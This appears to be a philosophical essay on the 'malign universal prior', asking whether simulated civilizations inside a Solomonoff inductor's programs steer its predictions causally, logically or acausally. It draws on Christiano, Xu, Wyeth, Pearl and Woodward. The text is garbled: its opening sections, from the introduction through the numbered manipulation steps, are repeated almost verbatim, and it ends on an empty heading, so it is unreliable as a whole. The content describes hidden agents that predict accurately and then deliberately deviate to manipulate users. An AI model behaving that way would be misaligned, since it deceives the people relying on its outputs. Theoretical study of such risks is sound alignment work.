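# Is simulators' influence on a Solomonoff inductor causal, logical or acausal?

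## The Solomonoff inductor and the civilizations inside its programs

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting data, developed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It takes a string of bits, such as the readings of a camera, and considers every computer program whose output begins with that string. Each program has a weight that halves with every additional bit of the program's length. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of these programs' total weight that belongs to those that output 1 next. A predictor that does this is called a Solomonoff inductor, and whoever acts on its predictions is its user.

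Some programs compute entire universes, and a universe that runs for long enough may develop inhabitants. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could discover that they affect other people's predictions and could deliberately shift them. Here, simulators are inhabitants who model other universes and attempt this. Much of the debate since then has taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026) lists ten posts that restate, extend or attack the idea.

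### The universal prior

The weighting of programs needs a fixed universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. For a string of bits x, the universal prior is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x. The weights have a simple origin. Someone who tosses a fair coin for every bit on the machine's input tape will produce a given program of length ℓ with probability 2 to the minus ℓ, so M(x) is the probability that a randomly typed program makes the machine print x first. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, add a condition that keeps the sum honest: p counts only if the machine has read exactly p, and nothing beyond it, at the step where it writes the last bit of x. Otherwise the same program would count again with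 every possible string of padding behind it.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024, so short programs contribute most of the sum. The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* therefore gives M(x) as roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

To predict, the inductor compares the weight behind x with the weight behind its possible continuations. Write x1 for the string x followed by a 1. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard rule: the probability that the next bit is 1, given x, is

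$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to slightly less than one because some programs print the string seen so far and then nothing more, as Marcus Hutter points out in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003). Mark Xu removes this shortfall in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) by normalizing. After seeing 0101, for example, he divides the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011 by their sum.

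On any sequence that some program can generate, the inductor's probability for the correct next bit converges rapidly to 1. But no computer can calculate M exactly, so any inductor that somebody builds must approximate it.

The most important feature of the definition for what follows is that the programs receive no input. Xu defines the prior over machines that run "with no input", and the inductor uses its data only afterwards, to strike out every program whose output disagrees with them. Nobody tells a program what x is, who is asking, or whether anyone is asking at all. This is also true of programs that use randomness. Troiani and Murfet distinguish deterministic programs from samplers, which read their own code and then read further bits as if these were coin tosses. The further bits are part of the string p, count towards its length, and contain no information from the user's world.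 A civilization inside a program therefore receives no information from the user, so it must have worked out for itself anything it knows about x.

### How a civilization could steer a prediction

Suppose the data come from a camera. Ideally, the program with the most weight would be the intended program, which outputs the data because it computes the process that produced them. It might compute the physics of the user's universe from the beginning, locate the camera and read off its bits. Xu gives a similar list of programs for predicting what a particular person will type next. The first three compute the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its start, and then pick out the typing. The fourth computes another universe whose inhabitants are modelling this one. All four can give the right answer, and the definition of M favours one over another only if it is shorter.

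The manipulation argument, as Christiano and Xu develop it, builds on that fourth entry.

1. Some short programs compute universes. Simple laws are enough for rich behaviour: the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, fits into a handful of bytes in some programming languages.
2. In some of these universes life evolves, and part of it comes to have preferences and to pursue them. Running time costs a program no weight, so the universe can go on until a civilization controls most of it.
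3. The civilization works out its own physics and finds that a short program would compute it. It infers that its universe has weight in the universal prior, and that its conduct therefore bears on the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.
4. It asks how a program would most simply read data out of a universe like its own, and arrives at a set of likely ways.
5. It models other universes, looks for inductors whose predictions guide decisions it cares about, and works out what data x such an inductor will have seen.
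6. It arranges the places where a program would probably read so that they spell out x, followed by whichever next bit serves its ends.

Christiano treats the two phases of the sixth step separately. While the civilization is spelling out x, it predicts accurately, which keeps its program among those that agree with the data. It deviates later, when a wrong prediction would be useful to it. This is why the title of Xu's essay and much of the later discussion use the word "malign".

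Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later deviates need not be longer than one that just predicts well. The deviation would add length only if somebody had written it into the code. Here the code contains laws of physics and a starting state, and the inhabitants themselves work out the plan to predict accurately and deviate later, so the plan adds no bits. This answers the obvious objection that the honest program will always outweigh the other because it is shorter. I think the argument depends most on this step.

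## The Solomonoff inductor and the civilizations inside its programs

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting data that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It starts with a string of bits, such as a camera's readings, and uses every computer program whose output begins with that string. Each program has a weight, which halves for each additional bit of program length. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the total weight belonging to programs that output 1 next. A Solomonoff inductor is a predictor that works this way, and its user is whoever acts on its predictions.

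Some programs compute entire universes, and a universe that runs for long enough may develop inhabitants. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that such inhabitants could discover that they affect other people's predictions and could deliberately shift them. Inhabitants who model other universes and attempt this are simulators. Much of the debate since then has taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026) lists ten posts on the argument and its variations.

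### The universal prior

The weighting of programs needs a fixed universal Turing machine U, an idealized computer that can run any program. For a string of bits x, the universal prior is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x. The weights have a simple origin. Someone who tosses a fair coin for every bit on the machine's input tape will produce a given program of length ℓ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so M(x) is the probability that a random program makes the machine print x first. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state a condition that prevents double counting: p enters the sum only if the machine has read exactly p, and nothing beyond it, at the step where it writes the last bit of x. Otherwise the same program would count again with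 every possible string of padding behind it.

Short programs contribute most of the sum because ten extra bits divide a program's weight by 1,024. According to the introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory*, M(x) is therefore roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

To predict, the inductor compares the weight behind x with the weight behind its possible continuations. Write x1 for the string x followed by a 1. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard rule, by which the probability that the next bit is 1, given x, is

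$$\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

The probabilities that the bit after x is 0 or 1 add up to less than one because some programs print x and then nothing more, as Marcus Hutter (2003) points out in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) normalizes the probabilities so that they add up to one. After seeing 0101, for example, he divides the prior probabilities of 01010 and 01011 each by their sum.

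The inductor's probability for the correct next bit converges rapidly to 1 on any sequence that a program can generate. But no computer can calculate M exactly, so any inductor that somebody builds must approximate it.

The manipulation argument depends on the fact that, by definition, the programs receive no input. The inductor does take in data, but it uses them only to eliminate every program whose output disagrees with them. A program is given no information about what x is, who is asking, or whether anyone is asking, so a civilization inside it must work out for itself anything it knows about x. This also holds for programs that use randomness. Troiani and Murfet distinguish deterministic programs from samplers, which read their own code and then read further bits as if these were coin tosses. The further bits are part of the string p and count towards its length, and they contain no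 information from the user's world.

### How a civilization could steer a prediction

Suppose the data come from a camera. Ideally, the most weight would go to the intended program, which outputs the data because it computes the process that produced them. It might compute the physics of the user's universe from the beginning, locate the camera and read off its bits. Xu lists similar programs for predicting what a particular person will type next. One computes the person and their immediate surroundings, another computes the whole Earth, and a third computes the whole universe from its start. Each then picks out the typing. A fourth program computes some other universe whose inhabitants are modelling this one. All four can give the right answer, and the prior ranks them by length alone.

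The manipulation argument, as Christiano and Xu develop it, builds on that fourth entry.

1. Some short programs compute universes. Simple laws are enough for rich behaviour: the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, fits into a handful of bytes in some programming languages.
2. In some of these universes life evolves, and part of it comes to have preferences and to act on them. Running time costs a program no weight, so the universe can go on until a civilization controls most of it.
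3. The civilization works out its own physics and finds that a short program would compute it. It infers that its universe has weight in the universal prior, and that its conduct therefore bears on the predictions of anyone who uses that prior.
4. It asks how a program would most simply read data out of a universe like its own, and arrives at a set of likely ways.
5. It models other universes, looks for inductors whose predictions guide decisions it cares about, and works out what data x such an inductor will have seen.
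6. It arranges the places where a program would probably read so that they spell out x, followed by whichever next bit serves its ends.

The last step has two phases, which Christiano treats separately. While the civilization is outputting x, it predicts accurately, which keeps its program among those that agree with the data. Later, it distorts a prediction when doing so would be useful to it. This is why the word "malign" appears in the title of Xu's essay and in much of the later discussion.

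Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later deviates need not be longer than one that just predicts well, so the second need not always outweigh the first. The deviation adds length only if somebody has written it into the code. Here the code contains laws of physics, a starting state and a way of reading out data. The inhabitants arrive at the plan to predict accurately and deviate later by thinking, so the plan adds no bits.

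### Output rules

To output anything, a program that computes a universe also needs an output rule, which specifies which features of that universe to write out as data. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life, the rule might output the state of one particular cell at regular intervals, whether a certain pattern is present in some region, or whether the total number of cells is odd or even. Xu also imagines a program that computes our own universe and, from the year 2100, writes a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. People could control that program's output by shipping iron to the Moon or removing it, but they would gain very little, because the rule takes so many bits to state that the program has almost no weight.

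Every pairing of a universe with an output rule is a separate program with its own length. The same civilization therefore occurs in many programs, most of which output something it cannot control. A civilization broadcasts by arranging its universe so that a likely output rule reads off a sequence it has chosen. The inhabitants cannot observe which rule applies, since nothing in their universe depends on what the program outputs, so they can only rank the candidates by simplicity. For example, a cell that was alive in the starting pattern is easier to specify than an arbitrary cell elsewhere, and reporting its state directly is simpler than reporting the reverse. They can also broadcast in many places at once. Since weight falls off exponentially with complexity, Xu thinks a few very small regions might give them most of the influence they could ever have.

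A civilization would face physical difficulties in controlling what the simplest rules read. These rules start reading at the first moment of the universe, so their output will have departed from x by the time a civilization appears. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the intended program has the same problem, because the camera also starts recording late in the history of its universe and the program must specify when. Other simple rules read a cell at every tick of the clock, perhaps faster than any machine in that universe could change it. A civilization could prepare the whole sequence in advance and play it out quickly or, if its physics forbids even that, use the simplest rule it can control. These replies don't establish that controllable rules take few bits to specify, but they do establish that the right comparison is between the bits it takes to read a broadcast and the bits it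 takes to find one camera on one planet.

### A worked example

Suppose the inductor has seen the data x and only two programs matter. The intended program is 1,000 bits long and continues x with a 0. The simulators' program is 990 bits long, including its output rule. If the simulators broadcast, their program outputs x and continues with a 1. If they don't, it never outputs x, and the inductor drops it.

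| The simulators | M(x) | M(x1) | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| broadcast | $2^{-990} + 2^{-1000}$ | $2^{-990}$ | 1024/1025, about 0.999 |
| do not broadcast | $2^{-1000}$ | 0 | 0 |

The first fraction comes from multiplying top and bottom by $2^{1000}$, which gives the simulators' program a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the intended program a weight of 1. The true figure in the second row is slightly above 0, because some much longer programs also output x followed by a 1.

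The simulators' program is 990 bits long in both rows, so broadcasting affects only whether its weight counts towards x1. As long as this program and the intended program both match the data, the odds between them stay at 1,024 to 1 regardless of the length of x, so the simulators do not gain on the intended program by being right for a long time. Their program can also mislead the user only once, because if the user then observes a 0, the inductor eliminates that program and only the intended one remains. Christiano therefore describes simulators that deviate as giving up some of their weight in the prior in exchange for influence.

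The program lengths are stipulated, and the result is very sensitive to them. The probability of a 1 would be 1/2 if the simulators' program were 1,000 bits long, but 1/1025 if it were 1,010 bits long. Whether real simulators would have the shorter program is disputed.

Christiano thought that programs of this kind probably make up the largest part of the universal prior wherever someone uses it for a meaningful decision. Xu estimates how long such a program would be. The rules of the Game of Life might take 4 bytes, a starting pattern 8 and an output rule 2, from which Xu arrives at about 16 bytes, with a cautious range of 10 to 1,000. The data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, far more than a program with simulators in it would need. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, because it assumes that some arrangement of cells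 in an eight-by-eight square eventually leads to intelligent life. The support for this is that patterns of ten or twelve cells can grow without limit or, in a variant of the game, copy themselves, which is far short of producing a civilization.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes a calculation by Wei Dai for the case where the user's universe and the simulators' universe have the same laws of physics. The intended program then consists of those laws, the starting conditions of the user's universe and a pointer to the user's planet. The simulators' program consists of the same laws, the starting conditions of their own universe and a pointer to a copy of the user's world that they have built. The laws add the same length to both programs, and Dai sees no reason why the rest should be much longer for the simulators, because their technology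 and intentions follow from the starting conditions and need no separate description.

Wyeth allows the two universes to have different laws, and finds that the question is then roughly whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to specify than the pointer to one particular predictor in the user's universe. That pointer takes many bits, because under the prior the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and the intended program has to single out a sensor on an inhabited planet. Simulators are interested only in places where someone is making decisions, so their program gets most of this information without extra bits. Wyeth cannot tell which description is shorter, and lists further demands on the simulators: their universe must produce intelligent life fairly early, they must have enormous computing power to spare, and they must care a great deal about what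 happens in universes they will never see. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Others reject the reasoning as well as the bit counts. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) wrote that the argument had never made sense, for a simple reason that neither side had discussed.

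### Three candidate answers

Even if we grant the 990 bits, it remains unclear whether the simulators' influence on the user is causal, logical or acausal. Nothing travels from their universe to the user's as light or a radio message would, so Wyeth writes of "acausal attacks". But the sum that defines M(x) includes the simulators' program, so the inductor's computation includes their universe and the decision they make in it.

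- **Causal:** an inductor that executes the 990-bit program step by step contains the simulators' decision as an event, and a chain of further events leads from it to the prediction.
- **Logical:** what the 990-bit program outputs is the same wherever anyone computes it, and the simulators, whose deciding is part of that computation, settle the output and with it the value of M(x1)/M(x).
- **Acausal:** the simulators choose their broadcast by reasoning about users from whom they receive no signal, and the users can reason about the simulators in turn.

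## Causal influence: the path from a simulator's decision to the prediction

The simulators' decision and the prediction that the user reads can both be events in a single computer. Whether one causes the other depends on what causation is, which philosophers dispute. Interventionism suits this case well because it defines causes by what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed its best-known versions. In their versions, X causes Y if some intervention that directly changes only X would also change Y.

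### The interventionist test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the difference between intervening and observing with a barometer. When atmospheric pressure falls, the barometer's reading drops and a storm often follows, so a low reading is evidence of a storm. But moving the needle by hand has no effect on the weather. In Pearl's notation, do(X = x) means that an intervention sets X to x, so in this example

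$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) > P(\text{storm})$$

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm})$$

Pearl describes a system by one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes. To intervene on X is to replace the equation for X with X = x and keep all the other equations. Woodward instead lists four conditions that an intervention I on X must meet if it is to show whether X causes Y:

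1. I alone settles the value of X.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because of a placebo effect.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from X to Y.

In a deterministic system, the causal effect on Y of changing X from x′ to x is the difference between the values that Y would take under the two interventions, in given background circumstances B:

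$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

Nobody needs to be able to carry out the intervention. Any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, but Woodward still counts the moon's gravity as a cause of the tides, because we can work out from Newtonian mechanics how they would change if only the moon's pull changed.

### From the decision to the user's act

Applying this test to a Solomonoff inductor goes beyond what these philosophers wrote about. Suppose we have a running inductor, which executes its programs, and, as in the earlier example, the simulators' program is 990 bits long and the intended program is 1,000. The simulators have already broadcast x and are choosing the next bit. The user will approve a project if the predicted probability of a 1 is above one half. A technician pauses the computer, changes the memory cells that encode the simulators' decision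 so that they encode the opposite one, and lets the computer resume.

| Stage | The simulators choose 1 | The technician sets the decision to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | send a 1 | send a 0 |
| Event in the computed universe | their machinery makes a cell live | their machinery makes the cell die |
| Feature that the output rule reads | live cell | dead cell |
| Bit that the program writes | 1 | 0 |
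| Weight behind x1 in the mixture of programs | $2^{-990}$ | 0 |
| Prediction: probability of a 1 | 1024/1025 | 0 |
| User's act | approves the project | rejects the project |

The causal effect of the decision on the prediction is therefore 1024/1025, or about 0.999. The technician could test each link separately. For example, overwriting the bit the program wrote would change the prediction but not the decision, so the influence runs in only one direction.

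The technician's edit can meet all four of Woodward's conditions. It alone determines the decision, because it replaces whatever the simulators' earlier thoughts would have led to. It does not change the intended program, the data or the programs' weights. The technician can choose the new decision by coin toss, so that nothing else that affects the prediction influences the edit. Finding the right cells would be extremely hard, since a civilization's decision might occupy a vast number of them. But the edit is much easier to describe than a way of moving the moon without disturbing the tides.

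In a running inductor, the simulators that the 990-bit program computes consist of states of the user's hardware. The path from their decision to the user's act therefore lies entirely within the user's universe, which makes the influence causal in an ordinary sense. It probably also passes the stricter test of some philosophers, who require a continuous physical process that carries energy or another conserved quantity from cause to effect. The electrical activity in the computer is a good candidate for such a process.

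The path depends on three background conditions. The inductor must run the program long enough to reach the simulators' decision, which could take an enormous amount of computing. The output rule must read something the simulators can affect, or the technician's edit will change the broadcast but not the output. The program's output must also have matched all of x.

This last condition means that the simulators' earlier choice to broadcast x is also a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on an interventionist view, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death. A civilization's failure to broadcast can likewise cause a prediction of 0.

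How much one decision changes the prediction depends on how the computer runs the programs. Suppose two 991-bit programs replace the 990-bit one, and they compute the same universe but read the simulators' broadcast in different places. Their combined weight is the same as before. If the inductor runs the programs separately, it contains two instances of the civilization, and editing the decision in one of them lowers the prediction from 0.999 to 512/1025, or about 0.5. If the inductor instead computes the universe once and applies both output rules, it contains only one instance, and the same edit lowers the prediction to 0. The inhabitants cannot observe which arrangement they are in.

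A decision can also affect the prediction without affecting what the user does. Suppose three civilizations, each in its own 990-bit program, all send a 1. Editing one civilization's decision lowers the prediction from almost 1 to about 0.67, and the user still approves the project. Interventionists handle such cases by combining interventions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a gunman shoots someone whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot. If we stop the second gunman from shooting, the victim's death depends on the first. Similarly, if the technician first sets one civilization's bit to 0, editing another's lowers the prediction from 0.67 to 0.33, and the user no longer approves the project. Each civilization therefore contributes to the approval, although none was individually necessary for it.

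### A duplicate civilization elsewhere

Now suppose that a separate universe exists outside the user's computer, with the same laws and starting state as the one that the 990-bit program computes. The civilization there makes the same decision as the simulators in the computer. If someone intervened to make this duplicate civilization send a 0, its broadcast would change, but the user's computer would run as before and still predict a 1 with probability 0.999. The duplicate's decision therefore has no causal influence on the prediction.

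This is so even though the two decisions always match when nobody interferes. If the user learned what the duplicate civilization had decided, that would be excellent evidence of what the program would output, just as a barometer reading is evidence of a storm. Entangled particles are a closer comparison. A conservation law links the spins of two such particles, but nobody can use one particle to manipulate the other, and most physicists conclude that neither spin causes the other.

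Cole Wyeth's phrase "acausal attacks" therefore fits the duplicate civilization better than the simulators inside the computer. Interventions on a single instance of a computation cannot settle whether the duplicate has some other kind of control over the prediction, because that question is about the computation's output wherever the computation occurs.

### The decision and the memory cells

If the simulators consist of memory states, perhaps the memory cells cause the prediction and the decision does not. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued similarly about minds and brains. In passages quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, he argues that an event can have at most one sufficient cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach. On the view Kim attacked, her eating has a sufficient physical cause and a distinct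 mental one. Kim considered it absurd for the eating to have two sufficient causes. By the same reasoning, the electrical states of the memory cells suffice to produce the prediction, so the decision does not cause it.

Some philosophers have turned this into an argument within interventionism. The decision supervenes on the memory cells, which means, as Gebharter (2024) explains, that the decision cannot change unless the cells do. To test whether the decision causes the prediction, we must change the decision without changing the prediction's other causes, which seem to include the states of the memory cells. It would follow that no intervention on the decision is possible and that the decision causes nothing.

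Woodward replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) that arguments like this rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed, and he develops the point in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022). An intervention on a higher-level variable simultaneously changes the lower-level state that realizes it. That state is not a confounder, which is a separate factor that could produce a misleading correlation. Atmospheric pressure is a confounder in the barometer example because it affects the storm by a route that does not involve the needle. The memory cells that encode a decision provide no such second route. The technician changes the decision by changing the cells, which is what an intervention on the decision should do.

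*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) continues the dispute by answering Gebharter's argument that causal Bayesian networks, the mathematical theory on which interventionism relies, support Kim's conclusion. How the dispute is resolved makes little difference to whether the simulators' influence is causal. If Kim is right, the simulators' decision does not cause anything, but neither does anyone else's. The user's decision to approve the project, for example, causes nothing because the user's brain state is sufficient for its supposed effects. The memory states that realize the simulators' decision would still cause the prediction.

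In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) raise a different difficulty by arguing that a whole and its working parts do not cause each other's behaviour. They criticize a cookbook for saying that microwaves make the molecules in food move and rub together, and that the friction produces heat. The motion does not cause the heat, because the heat consists of the motion. One of their reasons is that cause and effect should be distinct events, whereas a change in the parts is already a change in the whole. It would therefore be wrong to say that the memory cells cause the decision they encode, or that the decision causes the states of those cells.

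This does not remove the path to the prediction, because the decision and the prediction are in different memory cells at different times. Craver and Bechtel discuss a similar case, in which a man called Hal starts to play tennis and his muscle cells absorb more glucose. His playing consists partly of activity where nerves meet muscles, which causes changes in other parts of his cells. Craver and Bechtel call this a mechanistically mediated effect, which combines a part-whole relation with ordinary causation among the parts. Likewise, the simulators' decision consists of the states of certain memory cells, which cause later states of the cells that hold the prediction.

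Their analysis does correct one way of describing the influence. The simulators are part of the inductor, so "the simulators cause the inductor to predict a 1" treats a part as acting on the whole. Craver and Bechtel consider a general who dies of a heart attack. Her heart stops, and her other tissues lose their oxygen and stop working. This loss of function is her death rather than a cause of it. Similarly, the decision causes a memory register to hold the number 1024/1025, and the register's holding that number is the inductor's prediction. The user is not part of the inductor, so the user's act is an ordinary effect of the decision.

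Craver and Bechtel grant that none of their arguments is decisive. *Mechanisms and Downward Causation* accepts their division into a causal and a non-causal component but argues that their account needs modifying to cover apparent cases of wholes acting on parts. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* argues that experiments which seem to show such causation use "fat-handed" interventions, which affect a whole and its parts at once. Both papers allow one part of a computer to causally affect another.

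### Determinism

The simulators' decision can affect the program's output even though the program is deterministic. The program's text settled the output before the computer had computed any inhabitants, but the output can still depend on the steps in between. Once somebody tips the first domino in a row, the last one is certain to fall, yet removing a domino from the middle would leave it standing. The definition of causal effect above is specifically for deterministic systems. Anyone who rejects the simulators' influence because their program is deterministic must also deny that one domino knocks over the next in a deterministic world.

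Perhaps the worry is about freedom. According to Peter Menzies and Huw Price, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. On some views of free will, an act is not free if earlier events determined it, so the simulators would have no free acts. But the technician, if free, could still change the prediction by setting the decision, so the decision would count as a cause even on this theory. Interventionism doesn't require a free agent, since a stray particle that flipped the right memory cells could serve as an intervention.

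Pearl sees a problem with applying causal concepts to a whole universe, because nothing outside it can intervene. He writes that "causality disappears because interventions disappear". His claim is controversial, but it would not support the objection even if true. The user and the technician are outside the universe that the program computes, and they can change its state through the computer's memory. The decision is also only a small part of that universe.

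### Would a different decision need a different program?

A harder version of the determinism objection starts from the fact that the laws and starting state in the 990-bit program settle the simulators' decision. If the simulators had sent a 0 under the same laws and from the same start, a different program would have had to compute them. That program would be another hypothesis in the inductor's mixture, with its own length and weight. Asking what would have happened if the simulators had decided differently therefore seems to compare two hypotheses rather than two decisions by the same civilization.

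The problem is worse for mathematical facts, such as what a program outputs. The laws of nature might have been different, but a given program could not have had a different output, just as 7 could not have been even. On David Lewis's and Robert Stalnaker's theories of conditionals, every statement about what would follow from an impossibility is automatically true. It would therefore be true that if the program had output a 0, the prediction would have been 0, and also true that if the program had output a 0, the prediction would have been 0.999.

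The technician's edit avoids this problem because it changes the computer's state and leaves the program's text alone. The computer departs from the program for one step, then follows the same rules as before. Pearl's interventions all work this way, suspending the rule that normally determines one variable and keeping the others, so the objection that a system under intervention no longer follows its original rules would apply to every intervention.

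Lewis treated ordinary deterministic causation in a similar way. To decide what would have happened if some event had been different, he considered a world that matches ours until shortly before the event, departs from our laws in one small place, which he called a small miracle, and then runs lawfully. The lecture notes *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* explain how he applied this to a person who could have raised a hand but did not. If the person had raised it, a small miracle would have occurred beforehand, but raising the hand would not have caused the miracle. Similarly, if the simulators had sent a 0, an earlier step would have departed from the program. In that sense they could have sent a 0, but it does not follow that they could have made the computer break its rules or changed the length of their program.

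The technician's edit would be a miracle to the simulators because it violates their laws, but it breaks no law of the user's universe. It matters where the technician makes the edit, because a change to the starting state might prevent the civilization from ever existing, and the program would then stop matching x. Woodward (2023) argues in *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* that it is unclear where to insert Lewis's miracles without information about causes. Here, the technician has to know which memory states encode the decision and which other states lead from it to the output.

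Rewriting the program would be a very different operation. Suppose it takes 60 extra bits to specify which memory cells to change and when. The new program would be 1,050 bits long and have less than one part in a billion billion of the original's weight. Both programs would have been in the mixture from the start, and the original would still output a 1. Comparing them therefore doesn't show what the simulators' decision does in the original program.

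The objection does succeed against the claim that the simulators cause the value of M(x1)/M(x), because that ratio is a number and no event in a computer can change it. If the ratio is 1024/1025 and the technician's edit makes the inductor print 0, the inductor's output is wrong. Woodward distinguishes two kinds of intervention. On the stricter one, we must have a coherent idea of how the same thing could take either value. A raven cannot become a lizard, so an animal's species fails this requirement, and so does the output of a fixed program. On the looser one, we may set any variable in an equation and calculate the rest. The program's output would then count as a cause of the ratio, but being a kitten would also count as a cause of being warm-blooded.

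The memory cells of a running inductor meet even the stricter requirement, since the same cells can encode either decision. The simulators therefore causally influence what a particular machine predicts, and they can do so only if that machine runs their program.

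## Inductors that do not run the simulators' universe

The Solomonoff prior is a mathematical function, so it does not run programs, although Mark Xu writes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that it "is running all possible Turing machines". Only a machine used to calculate predictions can run the simulators' program, and several kinds of inductor would never run it.

### The ideal inductor

The ideal inductor predicts with the exact values of M, which no computer can calculate. Suppose a program could output M(x) for any string x. We could then write another program that builds a sequence bit by bit, always printing whichever next bit has less weight. Since M(x0) and M(x1) add up to no more than M(x), each printed bit would at least halve the weight, so the first n bits would have a weight of at most $2^{-n}$. But the program that prints the sequence has some fixed length, say 5,000 bits,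 and therefore gives everything it prints a weight of at least $2^{-5000}$. The first 5,001 bits would then need a weight of at most $2^{-5001}$ and at least $2^{-5000}$, which is impossible.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists the prior's incomputability among the well-known problems of Solomonoff's framework, along with its dependence on the choice of universal machine. The prior probability of a string x is a sum over the programs that print x, and no general method can determine which programs those are. A program that has run for a billion years without printing x may still print it a year later.

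No process carries out the ideal inductor's calculation, so the calculation contains no events for the simulators' decision to cause. An exception might be a universe whose physics allows hypercomputation, meaning physical processes that compute what no Turing machine can. If a device there ran every program forever and then reported M, the simulators' decision would be an event inside the device and a cause of the report. If the device's answers instead matched M as a brute law of nature, with no inner workings, the device would contain no such event.

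### Approximations that improve without limit

A computer can still approach M(x) from below. In round k, it runs the first k programs, in order of length, for k steps each. It then adds up the weights of those whose output so far begins with x. Call the total φ(x, k). Later rounds can add programs to this total but never remove any, so

$$\varphi(x,k) \le \varphi(x,k+1), \qquad \lim_{k\to\infty}\varphi(x,k) = M(x)$$

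In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues call such a function lower semicomputable. They contrast it with an estimable function, which a computer can calculate to any precision we specify in advance. M is not estimable, because we don't know at any round how much weight is still missing.

Estimates of M only rise as the computation runs, but the prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move in either direction. In the earlier example, suppose the 1,000-bit intended program finishes before the simulators' 990-bit one. The inductor at first gives probability 1 to a 0, which is how the intended program continues x. When the simulators' program has printed x but not the next bit, the probability of a 0 falls to 1/1025. When it prints the next bit, the probability of a 1 jumps from 0 to 1024/1025.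 A user who reads the prediction too early rejects the project, with no warning that the prediction is about to change.

An inductor of this kind eventually contains the causal path from the simulators' decision to the prediction, but it needs an enormous amount of computing power. Up to about $10^{298}$ programs are shorter than 990 bits, and the inductor starts all of them before it reaches the simulators' program. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if the simulators' program took only 16 bytes, as Xu estimates, more than $10^{38}$ programs could come before it, and the computer would then have to run a whole universe until a civilization appeared. The user would have to live in a universe with far more computing power than ours. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth therefore leaves open whether the argument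 applies to the approximations that a real robot would use.

### Time-limited inductors

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes an inductor that a computer could finish running. It considers only programs of some length N that run for at most T steps, and weights them equally. Short programs still count for more, because a program that ignores its last bits occurs once for every way of filling them in. The commenter says the inductor satisfies an analogue of Solomonoff's error bound, under which its total error over all the data, in bits, exceeds that of any predictor within both limits by at most that predictor's length.

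The causal path exists only if the inductor runs the program far enough to reach the simulators' decision. If the T steps run out while their universe is still a cloud of gas, there is no causal path.

Another commenter points out that our own universe takes so much computing that a time limit would usually exclude the intended program too. But if the two universes take similar amounts of computing per year, some limits would exclude only the simulators' program. The intended program has to run until somebody switches on a camera, while the simulators' program has to run until a civilization has modelled other universes and built the machinery to broadcast.

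When a limit excludes both, the inductor must rely on faster programs that capture regularities in the data without computing a universe, much as a weather forecast does without tracking every molecule. A critic in the same discussion argues that these programs' predictions could still be dishonest, because one of the programs could contain an agent with its own goals that predicts accurately almost all the time and deviates once, when it matters. The error bound permits this because it limits only the total error. The agent's influence would be causal, since the computer runs it, but the agent would not need a universe or a civilization around it.

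### Reasoning instead of running

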